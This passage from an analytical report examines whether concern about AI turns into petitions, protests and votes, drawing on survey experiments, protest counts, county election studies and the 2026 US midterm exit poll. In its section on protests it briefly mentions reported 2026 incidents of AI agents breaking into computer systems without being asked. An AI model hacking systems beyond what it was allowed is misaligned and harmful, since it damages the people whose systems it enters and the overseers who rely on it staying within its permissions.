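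A conjoint experiment could measure willingness to pay for safety by including a price in each proposal. If people accepted a stricter safety rule at $5 a month but rejected it at $20, researchers could estimate what the rule was worth to them. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals included no cost, so their respondents, like Gallup's, could choose safety without paying for it.

Economists can also calculate what reducing AI risk is worth without asking anyone about AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. If the risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5% of national income each year to reduce it could be justified, depending partly on how well the spending works.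 This calculation estimates what a society *should* pay if the risk is real. Voters who doubt that AI could kill them would not agree to pay 5% of their income, and no survey here included that question.

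## Whether concern leads people to sign, donate or protest

Petitions and marches are a better test of concern than survey answers, because signatures and marchers can be counted. People who tell a pollster that they would pay $10 a month more for electricity don't have to pay it. In an experiment on AI and jobs, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did.

### An experiment with real petitions

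The preregistered experiment comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer-reviewed. The researchers surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024.

About 3,300 randomly chosen people read nothing. The rest were split into three groups of about 2,700, and each group read a different short speech by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and combined both predictions and both promises. Readers had to answer questions about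 the speech correctly before they could continue.

All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. Next they saw three petitions on Change.org, a public website, each making the same case as one of the speeches. They chose one they were willing to sign, or none. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would feel exposed. The last screen of the survey gave people a link to the petition they had chosen.

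Even in the group that read no speech, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how far the other groups differed from this one, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
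| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The balanced speech made people more likely to want government action but less willing to ask for it. A researcher who measured only opinions would have recommended the speech to campaigners, even though using it might have reduced the number of signatures they collected.

Willingness fell mainly among people who had no clear view of AI's effect on jobs beforehand. The optimistic speech also reduced the share choosing the pessimistic petition by 2.3 percentage points, and the balanced speech reduced the share choosing the optimistic petition by 3.4 points.

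Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again. They found no remaining effect on demand for intervention or on support for any particular policy. With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 5 points, so they could easily have missed an effect that had shrunk by half. They do not report this test for willingness to sign.

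### From 43% to 3%

Almost 43% of the whole sample, about 4,900 people, said they would sign the petition, but only 320, or about one in fifteen of them, signed it on Change.org.

Saying yes in an anonymous survey takes almost no effort, but to sign, people had to leave the survey, open another website and support a cause in public. The link appeared only on the last screen, because the polling company did not allow Battiston and colleagues to show it as soon as people had chosen a petition. By then, some people may have lost interest or just wanted to finish. More would probably have signed if the link had come at once, so the 3% may understate how many were ready to act, though by much less than the 43% overstates it.

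The researchers calculate that if the whole population signed at the same rate, there would be 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. Those totals are unrealistic for a real campaign, because everyone in the survey was paid to spend about fifteen minutes on it, had just answered many questions about AI and automation, and was shown a link to a petition.

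People who chose different petitions also differed in how often they followed through.

| Petition | Willing to sign, among people who read no speech | Share of actual signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 17% | 36% |
| Balanced | 16% | 52% |
| Optimistic | 12% | 12% |

The pessimistic and balanced petitions were about equally popular in the survey, but the balanced one got many more signatures. By a rough calculation, 9% of those who chose the balanced petition signed it, compared with 6% for the pessimistic petition and 3% for the optimistic one. The people most negative about AI were therefore not the most likely to sign. One reason may be that a moderate petition is easier to support in public. In the second survey, people associated the balanced petition more with happiness and political correctness, and less with anger and fear, than the other two petitions.

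People also act in ways that petition websites don't record. In the second survey, about half said they had become politically active on AI or automation, or would in future, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. That figure includes people who only intended to act, and the petitions show that intentions can be unreliable.

Experiments can change how many people sign petitions, at least on subjects other than AI risk. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI systems raised the share of people signing real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Unlike a printed speech, an AI system can respond to what a person says. Participants were also paid to engage with the AI, and according to the paper, it may be difficult to get as much attention outside a survey.

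The same paper points out that studies measuring only attitudes can miss people who already agree with a cause but have not acted on it, which matters for AI risk. Most of the people Battiston and colleagues surveyed already wanted politicians to intervene, so a campaigner would only have needed to get them to sign.

### Does politicising AI put people off?

Battiston and colleagues found that when an invented politician was hopeful or undecided about AI, slightly fewer people said they would sign something. This result is narrower than their conclusion that "politicizing AI" reduces mobilisation, which they say helps to explain why politicians had said so little about it.

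The conclusion does not hold for the pessimistic speech, which is the closest of the three to a warning about AI. It raised willingness by an estimated 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3.

The study's design may also partly explain the falls for the other two speeches. People in the control group did not read a placebo text or answer questions about one, so they reached the petitions sooner and perhaps less tired. Reading a speech and passing a test on it may have made people in all three speech groups less willing to do anything more, and the pessimistic speech may have offset this by alarming its readers. Comparing the speeches with each other is fairer. Readers of the pessimistic speech were about 4 points more willing to sign than readers of either of the others, with a margin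 of error of only about 2.6 points. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that if politicians are going to talk about AI anyway, warnings mobilise more people than reassurance does.

The falls roughly doubled, to about 6.5 points, when the researchers kept only people who had made few mistakes on the test questions, so they suggest that the true effects may be larger than their main estimates. But this filter, like the 30-second rule in the mock-news experiment, removed careless people only from the groups that had something to read. That alone could make the speeches look more discouraging.

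Results for smaller groups are less certain. Both falls were about 5 points in the United States, while in Germany and Italy they were between 1 and 3 points and not statistically significant. The difference between the countries could also be due to chance. The pessimistic speech made people over 65 about 7 points more willing to sign, and people not in work about 5 points more willing. These two groups overlap because many people in them are retired. The researchers looked at a dozen groups in all, so one or two might show an effect by chance. If the effect is real, it suggests that people sign out of concern for others' jobs, since retired people have no jobs to lose.

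These results all measure what people said they would do. The researchers could record who clicked on the final link, but they could not match signatures on Change.org to the speeches. Even with perfect matching, 320 signatures would have been too few to detect a proportional effect on signing. If a speech cut signing by the same proportion as it cut willingness, the rate would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.8 points for a comparison between two of the groups.

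One speech is also probably not enough to politicise an issue. Politicisation usually means that parties take opposing sides and voters learn which side their own party is on. Here each person read one speech by an unnamed politician with no stated party, with no opposing reply. Each speech also ended with a promise to act, which may have made a petition seem unnecessary. Giving another group the same predictions without the promise could have tested this.

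The experiment is even weaker evidence about concern for AI safety. The speeches dealt with jobs, wages and the power of technology companies, and none mentioned extinction or loss of control. The survey asked about industrial robots as well as AI. The data come from the autumn of 2024, when party leaders in all three countries rarely mentioned AI in their Facebook posts or programmes. Two years later, American candidates were campaigning over data centres, so respondents today might react differently to a politician who brought up AI.

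### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues compared a wider range of harms, including extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilise the public against AI risks. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

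Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the best and worst from each, a method called maxdiff that Climate Power also used. On average, messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

In this study, a message was "mobilising" if participants picked it as more likely than others to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Elsewhere the paper says participants chose the most and least "compelling" messages, which is not quite the same, because a person can find a message about a child's death compelling and have no idea what to do about it.

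Nobody in the study had to take any action, and the method only ranks the messages. If a café asks its customers to pick the best and worst of four soups, it learns which soup they prefer, but not whether any of them will order soup. Messages about jobs could rank first whether all 18 messages would move people to act or none would.

Battiston and colleagues found that a gloomy speech about jobs had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs did better than messages about other harms. These findings are compatible because the messages that do best in a comparison could still have little effect.

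In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. A warning could therefore lead a worker to act by enrolling on a course rather than by signing a petition.

With only three messages per theme, one low-scoring message can considerably lower a theme's average. Without a message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. Better-written messages about existential risk might also have scored higher, although theme mattered more than style in the study.

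The paper's abstract says that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", which is stronger than the results support. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Younger adults were also more open to other abstract subjects, and 25- to 34-year-olds responded especially well to messages about inequality.

The researchers offer three psychological explanations for why existential risk performed poorly: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes dangerous, and engage less with things remote from their own experience. Other research supports each tendency, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of them affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

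Search data fit the idea that people respond more to concrete harms, although searching for a topic is a much smaller step than contacting a politician about it. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but they remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until then and rose in the same weeks.

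Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for people who might act. Using a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, they statistically sorted respondents into twenty groups with similar attitudes and recommended two to campaigners. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, fear for their own jobs and say they join protests much more often than average. "World Guardians" are older and better off, vote regularly and sign petitions. The researchers estimate that there are 20.2 million people in the first group and 31.2 million in the second.

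These groups could become an issue public for AI, but the survey does not show that they have. People who sign many petitions may be signing them for other causes, and World Guardians are more worried than average about climate change.

### How many people turn up

Protests against AI have so far been small, and people join them for different reasons. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants companies to stop developing the most powerful systems, fears for the future of humanity, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). In February 2026, PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a crowd whose concerns included safety, labour, democracy and art.

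Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that marchers in San Francisco in July mentioned rents, job cuts and the environment as well as existential risk. Students, AI professionals and longtime residents took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. In September, marchers in San Francisco asked the city to declare a local state of emergency over AI, according to Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*.

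Every marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, about a PauseAI march in November, spoke of extinction or loss of control. By contrast, Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reports that some protesters in New York on 19 November, when the AI company Anthropic listed its shares, also wanted to end wars and abolish the federal immigration enforcement agency.

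| Protest | Number of people | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, May 2024 | about 20 | ReadWrite |
| London, summer 2025 | a few dozen | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | about 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug, one of the organisers |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | nearly 200 | the organiser, Michaël Trazzi |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | about 400 | Financial Express |
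| San Francisco, July 2026 | over 200 | Hindustan Times, from the San Francisco Chronicle |
| San Francisco, September 2026 | dozens | Mediafax, from Euronews |
| London, November 2026 | hundreds | Yeni Şafak |
| San Francisco, 19 November 2026 | about 90 | Elbadil |
| New York, 19 November 2026 | about 30 | Elbadil |

These counts are rough. Two news outlets' figures for the same march in July differ by a factor of almost two. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is higher than Transformer's 300 partly because it covers everyone who came at any time, including to the discussions after the march. Organisers also have an interest in reporting high figures, although Trazzi put attendance at his March event at under 200 when he called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

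London's crowds grew from about 20 to about 300 in less than two years, too large a rise for counting errors to explain. Since February 2026 there has been no clear growth in either city. The San Francisco march on 11 July came before most of the summer's disclosures about AI agents that had broken into computer systems. The one on 17 September came after them, and KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that its organisers cited "unprovoked hacking" as a concern. It drew only dozens of people, but it began at nine on a Thursday morning, whereas the July march was on a Saturday. The incidents may have made people more willing to protest without producing a larger crowd.

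PauseAI's support also appears to be spread thinly. In May 2024 the group announced protests in 14 cities in 12 countries, though Gordon (2024) counted 13 countries in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*. Yet the London event that month drew about 20 people.

Existential risk came last in the message test, although many of these marches were about it. The test measured the average person's response, but a march of 300 depends on a few very unusual people. A warning of extinction could leave 999 people in a thousand unmoved and still persuade the last one to organise a protest, an effect that an average score cannot show. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act, but they think such people are untypical. Messages about jobs may therefore suit a campaign that needs a million signatures, while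 warnings of extinction may do more to recruit committed activists.

### Pledges, phone calls and membership

Campaigners have tried to make it easier to commit to a protest. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. The organisers argue that large marches can be powerful but small ones can send the wrong message. The page's designer agrees in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that it is "not obvious that small protests do anything".

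A conditional pledge should attract people who would march in a large crowd but not in a small one, because nobody risks turning up almost alone. It also requires very little of them until the total is close to the target of 100,000. But the organisers' counter showed only 1,056 pledges on 31 May 2026, about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked for updates, which commits them to nothing. If Pew is right that 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, the march needs fewer than one in a thousand of those adults.

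Polls on the same subject show much wider support than the march pledge. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' polling, 64% agreed and 5% favoured the status quo. The polling and the pledge ask for slightly different things, but that cannot explain why most people agreed in the polling while the pledge attracted about a thousand.

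Hundreds of public figures signed the statement, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Famous signatories can attract news coverage and show politicians that a cause has supporters on both the left and the right, but their signatures are poor evidence of how many ordinary people would act.

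Phoning a member of Congress takes more effort than signing a petition, and a legislator's staff may notice it more. The American website 5 Calls encourages people to phone their representatives about particular issues. In autumn 2026 it listed dozens of issues, and two of the top twelve concerned AI. This shows that the people who run the site thought AI deserved calls, but not how many calls anyone made. Its campaign page *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* combines electricity costs, jobs, bioweapons and threats to humanity, so even an exact count of calls would not show which risk prompted them.

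Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that researchers track campaign groups' membership and the donations they receive over several years. Joining and donating both require people to give something up, and records that begin before a major incident could show whether it brought in new supporters and whether they stayed. Researchers would need to check how each group defines a member, because a group that counts everyone on its mailing list will look much larger than one that counts only people who pay.

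## Whether concern about AI changes how people vote

Many more people vote than sign petitions or join marches, so even a small effect of concern about AI on voting could matter more than the protests have. Such an effect is also harder to detect, because a ballot records which candidate someone chose but not why, and most voters would probably have made the same choice if they had never heard of AI.

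### Three routes from an issue to a vote

People can vote for the candidate whose position on AI is closest to their own, or punish the politicians in office for how AI has turned out. The issue can also affect whether they vote at all.

Voting for the candidate whose position on AI is closest to one's own demands the most of a voter. She needs an opinion about what the government should do, the candidates must visibly differ, and she must know which of them is closest to her view. Candidates often have reasons to hide such differences. Micah Lasher, who won a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June 2026, said on election night that he would not take his cues from AI companies on protecting children, jobs or the environment, according to Fortune (2026). If every candidate in a race says this, people who worry about AI cannot use it to choose between them.

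Even when candidates clearly differ on AI, the issue changes votes only among people who would otherwise support the candidate whose position on it they oppose. A Democrat who wants strict AI rules will vote as she would have anyway if her party's candidate promises them. A Republican who wants the same rules may have to vote for someone she disagrees with on taxes and immigration. In the midterm exit poll, most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted Republican.

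Voters can punish those in office over AI without having a view on AI policy, even if the challenger has never mentioned the subject. People vote out mayors over potholes without reading the rival's plan for the roads. But they do need to think that something has gone wrong and that the government is responsible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

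In a review of research on technological change and politics, Gallego and Kurer (2022) note that people may not understand how much each cause contributes to economic change, and may blame other factors for the effects of technology. For example, a clerk who loses her job after her firm buys new software may blame immigration. It is also hard for voters to punish a government for a catastrophe that they only expect, unless they already consider its preparations a failure.

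Concern about AI can affect turnout only among people who are not certain to vote. Someone angry at her own party over AI may find it easier to stay at home than to vote for the other side. Staying at home changes the margin between the two candidates by one vote, while switching changes it by two. Exit polls cover only people who voted, so they miss those who stayed at home. No study seems to have measured whether concern about AI affects turnout.

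Asking people directly whether AI would change their vote is quick but unreliable. The Institute for Family Studies, an American research organisation, surveyed a national sample and several states and reports that people are willing to vote against candidates because of their positions on AI. The institute has publicly warned against preemption, meaning federal law that overrides states' own AI rules, although it says it worded its questions as neutrally as possible. The larger problem is that people were saying how they would vote in future, without having to follow through. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only about one in fifteen of those who said they would sign did so.

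### AI jobs and votes in American counties

Researchers can avoid relying on what people say by comparing election results in places where AI has arrived at different speeds. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, did this for the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024, using results from about 2,700 American counties. They measured AI's arrival with job adverts collected by the company Lightcast, counting those that asked for AI skills. Their measure of a county's exposure is, in words:

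change in exposure = sum over all occupations of (change in the share of the occupation's job adverts that ask for AI skills × the occupation's share of the county's workers in about 2009)

For example, if accountants made up 5% of a county's workers in 2009, and the share of accountancy job adverts asking for AI skills rose from 1% to 2%, accountants would add 0.05 percentage points to the county's exposure. The weights are based on 2009 employment, so recent changes in the local workforce can't affect them.

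A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (about 0.1 percentage points) raised the Democratic vote share by an estimated 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The estimated effect was about 5 points in Republican strongholds and about 2 points in Democratic ones.

Antoniades and colleagues compare changes in the vote between two elections, because places with many AI jobs, such as San Francisco, were liberal long before ChatGPT. A county that gave Democrats 80% in both elections has a change of zero, however many AI firms it has. They also compare counties within the same congressional district and adjust for education, unemployment, Chinese imports, industrial robots, trade unions, Covid-19 and other local conditions.

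These steps do not remove trends. Graduates moving to a county may have been shifting it towards the Democrats for years and may also have attracted AI employers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2020, before most firms had adopted AI, expecting to find no effect. The estimated effect of exposure on the Democratic vote share was only 0.4 points and not statistically significant. But the estimated effect on a county's chance of switching to the Democrats was 2.7 points, which was significant, compared with 6.4 points in the later period. The researchers treat this check as passed, although it supports the conclusion about vote share much better than the one about counties switching.

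The paper's exposure measure also has a weakness, because it uses changes in each county's own job adverts. Studies of this type usually multiply local employment by national trends in each occupation, so that local events cannot influence the result. With this paper's measure, a local boom could lead firms to advertise for AI skills and also change how people vote, without AI having caused either.

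Some of the published data also look wrong. The summary table lists an average rise in vote share of 5 points across counties between 2020 and 2024, and a rise of 71 points in one county. If these figures are for the Democratic share, as the rest of the paper implies, they are hard to believe, because the Democrats did worse nationally in 2024 than in 2020. The table may be mislabelled, but until the researchers explain the figures, the 3.4-point estimate deserves little weight.

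Even if the estimate is right, it does not measure the effect of worry. Antoniades and colleagues think AI hiring improved local economies and moderate voters rewarded the party of the sitting president, Joe Biden. In a large political survey, moderates and independents in more exposed places were less likely to report being unemployed and more likely to approve of Biden. The researchers also adjusted for how often people searched for AI on Google, to make it less likely that awareness of the technology explained the result.

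Their other explanation is that AI jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. Their own evidence for this is mixed. Among almost 6,000 people surveyed in both 2020 and 2024, those who had moved to more exposed districts were more likely to have a higher education, but they were not noticeably more likely to be liberals or Democrats, as they would be if the explanation were right.

The 2028 presidential election could help to distinguish between the two explanations. If voters reward the president's party for a good local economy, AI hiring should help the Republicans, but if AI hiring affects votes by attracting graduates, it should continue to help the Democrats. The 2026 midterms are a less useful test because the researchers expect weaker effects in other elections.

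Earlier research on automation found the opposite political effect. People whose jobs were more vulnerable to automation tended to support radical right-wing groups, as Dolan (2022) explains in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. The results are compatible because that research measured the risk of losing a job, while the county study measured demand for new skills. If AI starts to eliminate more jobs than it creates, the political effect in the same counties could reverse.

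### Experiments with candidates

Experiments avoid the problem that liberal places may attract AI firms. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in ten countries. Each participant read part of a speech in which a candidate promised to protect workers from one of three threats: offshoring (moving jobs abroad), automation and AI, or changes in what consumers buy. Some versions contained only this promise. Others added populist rhetoric, which sets ordinary people against an elite, or both populist rhetoric and ethno-nationalist rhetoric, which defines the nation by ethnicity.

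People were less supportive of protecting workers from technology than from the other threats. But workers who felt vulnerable to technology responded well to every style of speech. AI may therefore be a useful subject for a candidate who can reach those workers separately, but less useful in a speech to everybody.

All nine versions of the speech promised to protect workers, so the experiment can show that a promise about offshoring is more popular than one about AI, but not whether a promise about AI is more popular than no promise. For the same reason, it doesn't show that concern about AI has no effect on votes.

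Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that populist politicians emphasise offshoring over automation because economic nationalists agree on limiting imports but disagree on limiting automation. A tariff falls on foreign producers, while a limit on automation may protect American factory workers but hurt American firms that sell machines. A politician who promises to limit automation can therefore lose some voters who would have supported a tariff.

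Other experiments also suggest that offshoring makes people angrier than automation does. In Magistro, Borwein and colleagues' *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, 6,000 Americans and Canadians compared scenarios with different effects on jobs and prices and generally preferred generative AI to offshoring, according to PoliSciData's *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) describes research in which Americans were more likely to favour authoritarian leaders when companies moved jobs overseas than when automation threatened jobs, even though automation tends to destroy more of them.

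Most candidates in 2026, however, were deciding whether to spend their time on AI or on the cost of living, rather than choosing between AI and offshoring. None of these experiments compared AI with the cost of living.

The experiment that comes closest to testing every step from information to a vote predates ChatGPT. Heinrich and Witko (2022), in *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences*, told a random group of Americans how likely they were to lose their jobs to technology. Participants then chose between invented candidates with different priorities, in one version with party labels and in another without. If fear of losing their jobs led people to vote on that issue, those who had learned their risk should have been more likely to choose candidates who made employment a priority.

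The information made Republicans, and independents whose jobs were at low risk, slightly more supportive of Republican candidates, but it did not explain differences in how much support candidates gained from their priorities. IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, adds in its summary that the Democrats' reputation for supporting workers won them little support among people more exposed to automation. One possible reason is that worried voters fall back on the party they already trust, so worry can strengthen party loyalty as well as weaken it.

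Some researchers also use real campaigns as evidence. Antoniades and colleagues mention Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 warning about technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. But his defeat could have had many causes that an experiment would hold constant. Yang was a businessman who had never held office, he ran in a crowded field, and he campaigned before most people had used a chatbot.

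No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly varied a candidate's position on AI safety, or whether she accepts money from the AI industry. A conjoint experiment could vary both by asking each respondent to choose between two candidates whose party, funding and positions on AI, prices and immigration were assigned at random. The researchers could then estimate how many votes a candidate gains by supporting safety rules, and compare this with the effect of her party or her position on prices.

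An experiment testing whether a candidate's view of AI changes votes would have to include party labels. Without them, respondents might guess that a candidate who wants to regulate AI companies is a Democrat, and choose her because of her party. The experiment would also need to give plenty of other information about the candidates. If respondents see only a candidate's name and her view of AI, that view will look decisive because they have nothing else to judge her by. Lundgren and Tallberg found a 12-point advantage for safety over innovation, but their respondents chose between policy proposals with no candidates attached, so the result is a poor guide to how many votes a candidate would gain by favouring safety.

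### What the 2026 exit poll implies

Early exit poll figures from November 2026 seem to show that concern about AI had a large effect on how people voted. Among the 23% of the electorate who called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote, 66% backed Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives and 31% backed Republicans.

That 35-point lead means little until we know how everyone else voted. According to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026), Democrats won 56% of the national House vote and Republicans 42%. The votes of the other 77% follow from these figures:

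Democratic share = (56 − 0.23 × 66) ÷ 0.77 = 53%

Republican share = (42 − 0.23 × 31) ÷ 0.77 = 45%

| Voters | Democratic | Republican | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called AI and data centres crucial (23%) | 66% | 31% | 35 points |
| Everyone else (77%) | 53% | 45% | 8 points |
| All voters | 56% | 42% | 14 points |

The results are approximate because they combine early survey figures with a nearly final count. *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King, 2026) reported provisional shares of 56.1% and 42.4%, which would make the lead among everyone else about 7 points instead of 8.

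If AI caused the whole difference, then without it the 23% would have voted like everyone else, and the Democrats would have won nationally by about 8 points instead of 14. Because of AI, about 3 voters in every 100 would have switched from the Republicans to the Democrats, or roughly one in seven of those who called it crucial. That would be a remarkable effect for a single issue, and enough to decide close races, but the Democrats would still have comfortably won the national vote without it.

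The total effect could exceed this rough upper limit. Another 33% of voters called AI and data centres a major factor, but the calculation groups them with everyone else, so it misses any votes AI won the Democrats among them. It also leaves out anyone who voted only because of AI.

However, the same gap could appear even if AI had not changed any votes. The table implies that about 27% of people who voted Democratic called AI and data centres crucial, compared with about 17% of those who voted Republican. That 10-point difference is enough to make the group that gave AI the top rating lean heavily Democratic.

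Party loyalty can easily produce a difference of 10 points. When Pew asked about inflation in April 2026, the gap between the parties was 19 points, and it had been in the opposite direction under President Biden. President Trump's support for data centre construction gave Democrats a reason to rate that issue as important too.

Anger at the government could have had the same effect among people with no fixed party. King names the cost of living and the war with Iran as the main causes of the result. CBS News also reports that the economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. A voter furious about grocery prices might have decided in the spring to vote Democratic, and then in November called most of the issues on an exit pollster's list crucial, including AI.

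Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that Democrats had the advantage on every issue except immigration in NBC's exit polls, so their lead on AI was not unusual. If voters who cared most about healthcare or corruption were just as Democratic, the 35-point lead among those who cared about AI would need no separate explanation.

A more informative comparison would use only people who voted for Trump in 2024. If concern about AI changed votes, those who called AI crucial should have abandoned the Republicans more often than those who did not. This comparison would remove most of the effect of party loyalty, but Trump voters who had become angry about prices could still have both called AI crucial and switched. To account for that, researchers would need to have asked the same people about AI, prices and the president before the campaign began, then checked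 whether concern about AI predicted later switching among people equally unhappy about prices and the president.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Voters who can't tell candidates' positions apart may rely on a party's reputation. Political scientists use the term "issue ownership" when voters think one party handles an issue better than its rivals. For example, a voter who has read neither party's plan for hospitals may still trust one of them more with hospitals. When an issue that a party owns is in the news, the party can gain votes without changing its policies or persuading anyone to agree with it.

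In one poll, 43% of voters trusted neither party on AI. More attention to AI does not automatically help either party with these voters. Some may distrust both parties because they think both are too close to the industry, while others may not know what either party proposes. A party could win over the second group by publicising a clear policy, but the first might want it to refuse the industry's money.

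The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found weak party ownership of AI as an issue when it asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. Answers were less divided by party on AI regulation than on the other areas. Respondents were apparently less sure that their own side would have handled AI better.

By November the Democrats may have begun to gain an advantage on part of the issue. A Hart Research exit poll gave them a 21-point lead on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The figure comes from Climate Power, which has an interest in showing that the issue wins votes. It also concerns data centres, and voters can trust a party to protect water and electricity bills without trusting it to prevent AI catastrophes.

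A party's lead on one issue is weak evidence that it owns that issue when it is ahead on almost all of them. The Democrats won nationally by 14 points, so many voters would presumably have preferred them on any issue a pollster raised. To find out whether they own the issue of AI, researchers should compare their lead on AI with their average lead on other issues, and check whether that lead lasts when the party becomes less popular.

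Parties can more easily build ownership of an issue on which their voters already differ. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Borwein, Magistro and others. The researchers asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method to identify four groups of respondents with similar patterns of answers.

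Some people expected AI to assist workers and make products cheaper and better. Others expected companies to replace staff with AI and consumers to suffer too. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt, through retraining and other support. These beliefs followed existing political divisions, and the researchers think politicians could exploit them.

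The survey did not test whether concern about AI could change how people vote. It measured beliefs and policy preferences only once, and did not present people with candidates who disagreed about AI. It also cannot show whether people chose a party that matched their beliefs about AI or adopted the beliefs of a party they already supported. Dolan suggests that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders.

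If he is right, a clearer division between the parties on AI could have opposite effects on voting. Voters could more easily see which candidate was closer to their own view, which they need to know to vote on the issue. But a Republican worried about AI might respond to her party's optimism by worrying less, rather than by voting for a Democrat. Votes and views on AI would then match more closely, even though no one had changed their vote because of AI.

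## What the 2026 United States campaigns show

In 2026 American voters made several choices that involved AI. Unlike survey respondents who pick between invented candidates, they have to live with the results. But nobody assigned candidates, money or ballot questions at random, so causes other than AI could have produced each result.

### The Bores primary

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the party's primary in effect chooses its member of Congress. On 23 June 2026, Alex Bores, a state assembly member, lost that primary to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York transparency law for advanced AI. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that he also proposed independent safety tests for the most advanced models and a possible kill switch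 in case development turned catastrophic. So his campaign covered catastrophe as well as jobs and children's safety.

The primary had a big advantage as a test of whether voters cared about AI, because Democrats who did could vote for Bores without helping the Republicans. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) described the race as one of the purest tests of voter sentiment on AI that year.

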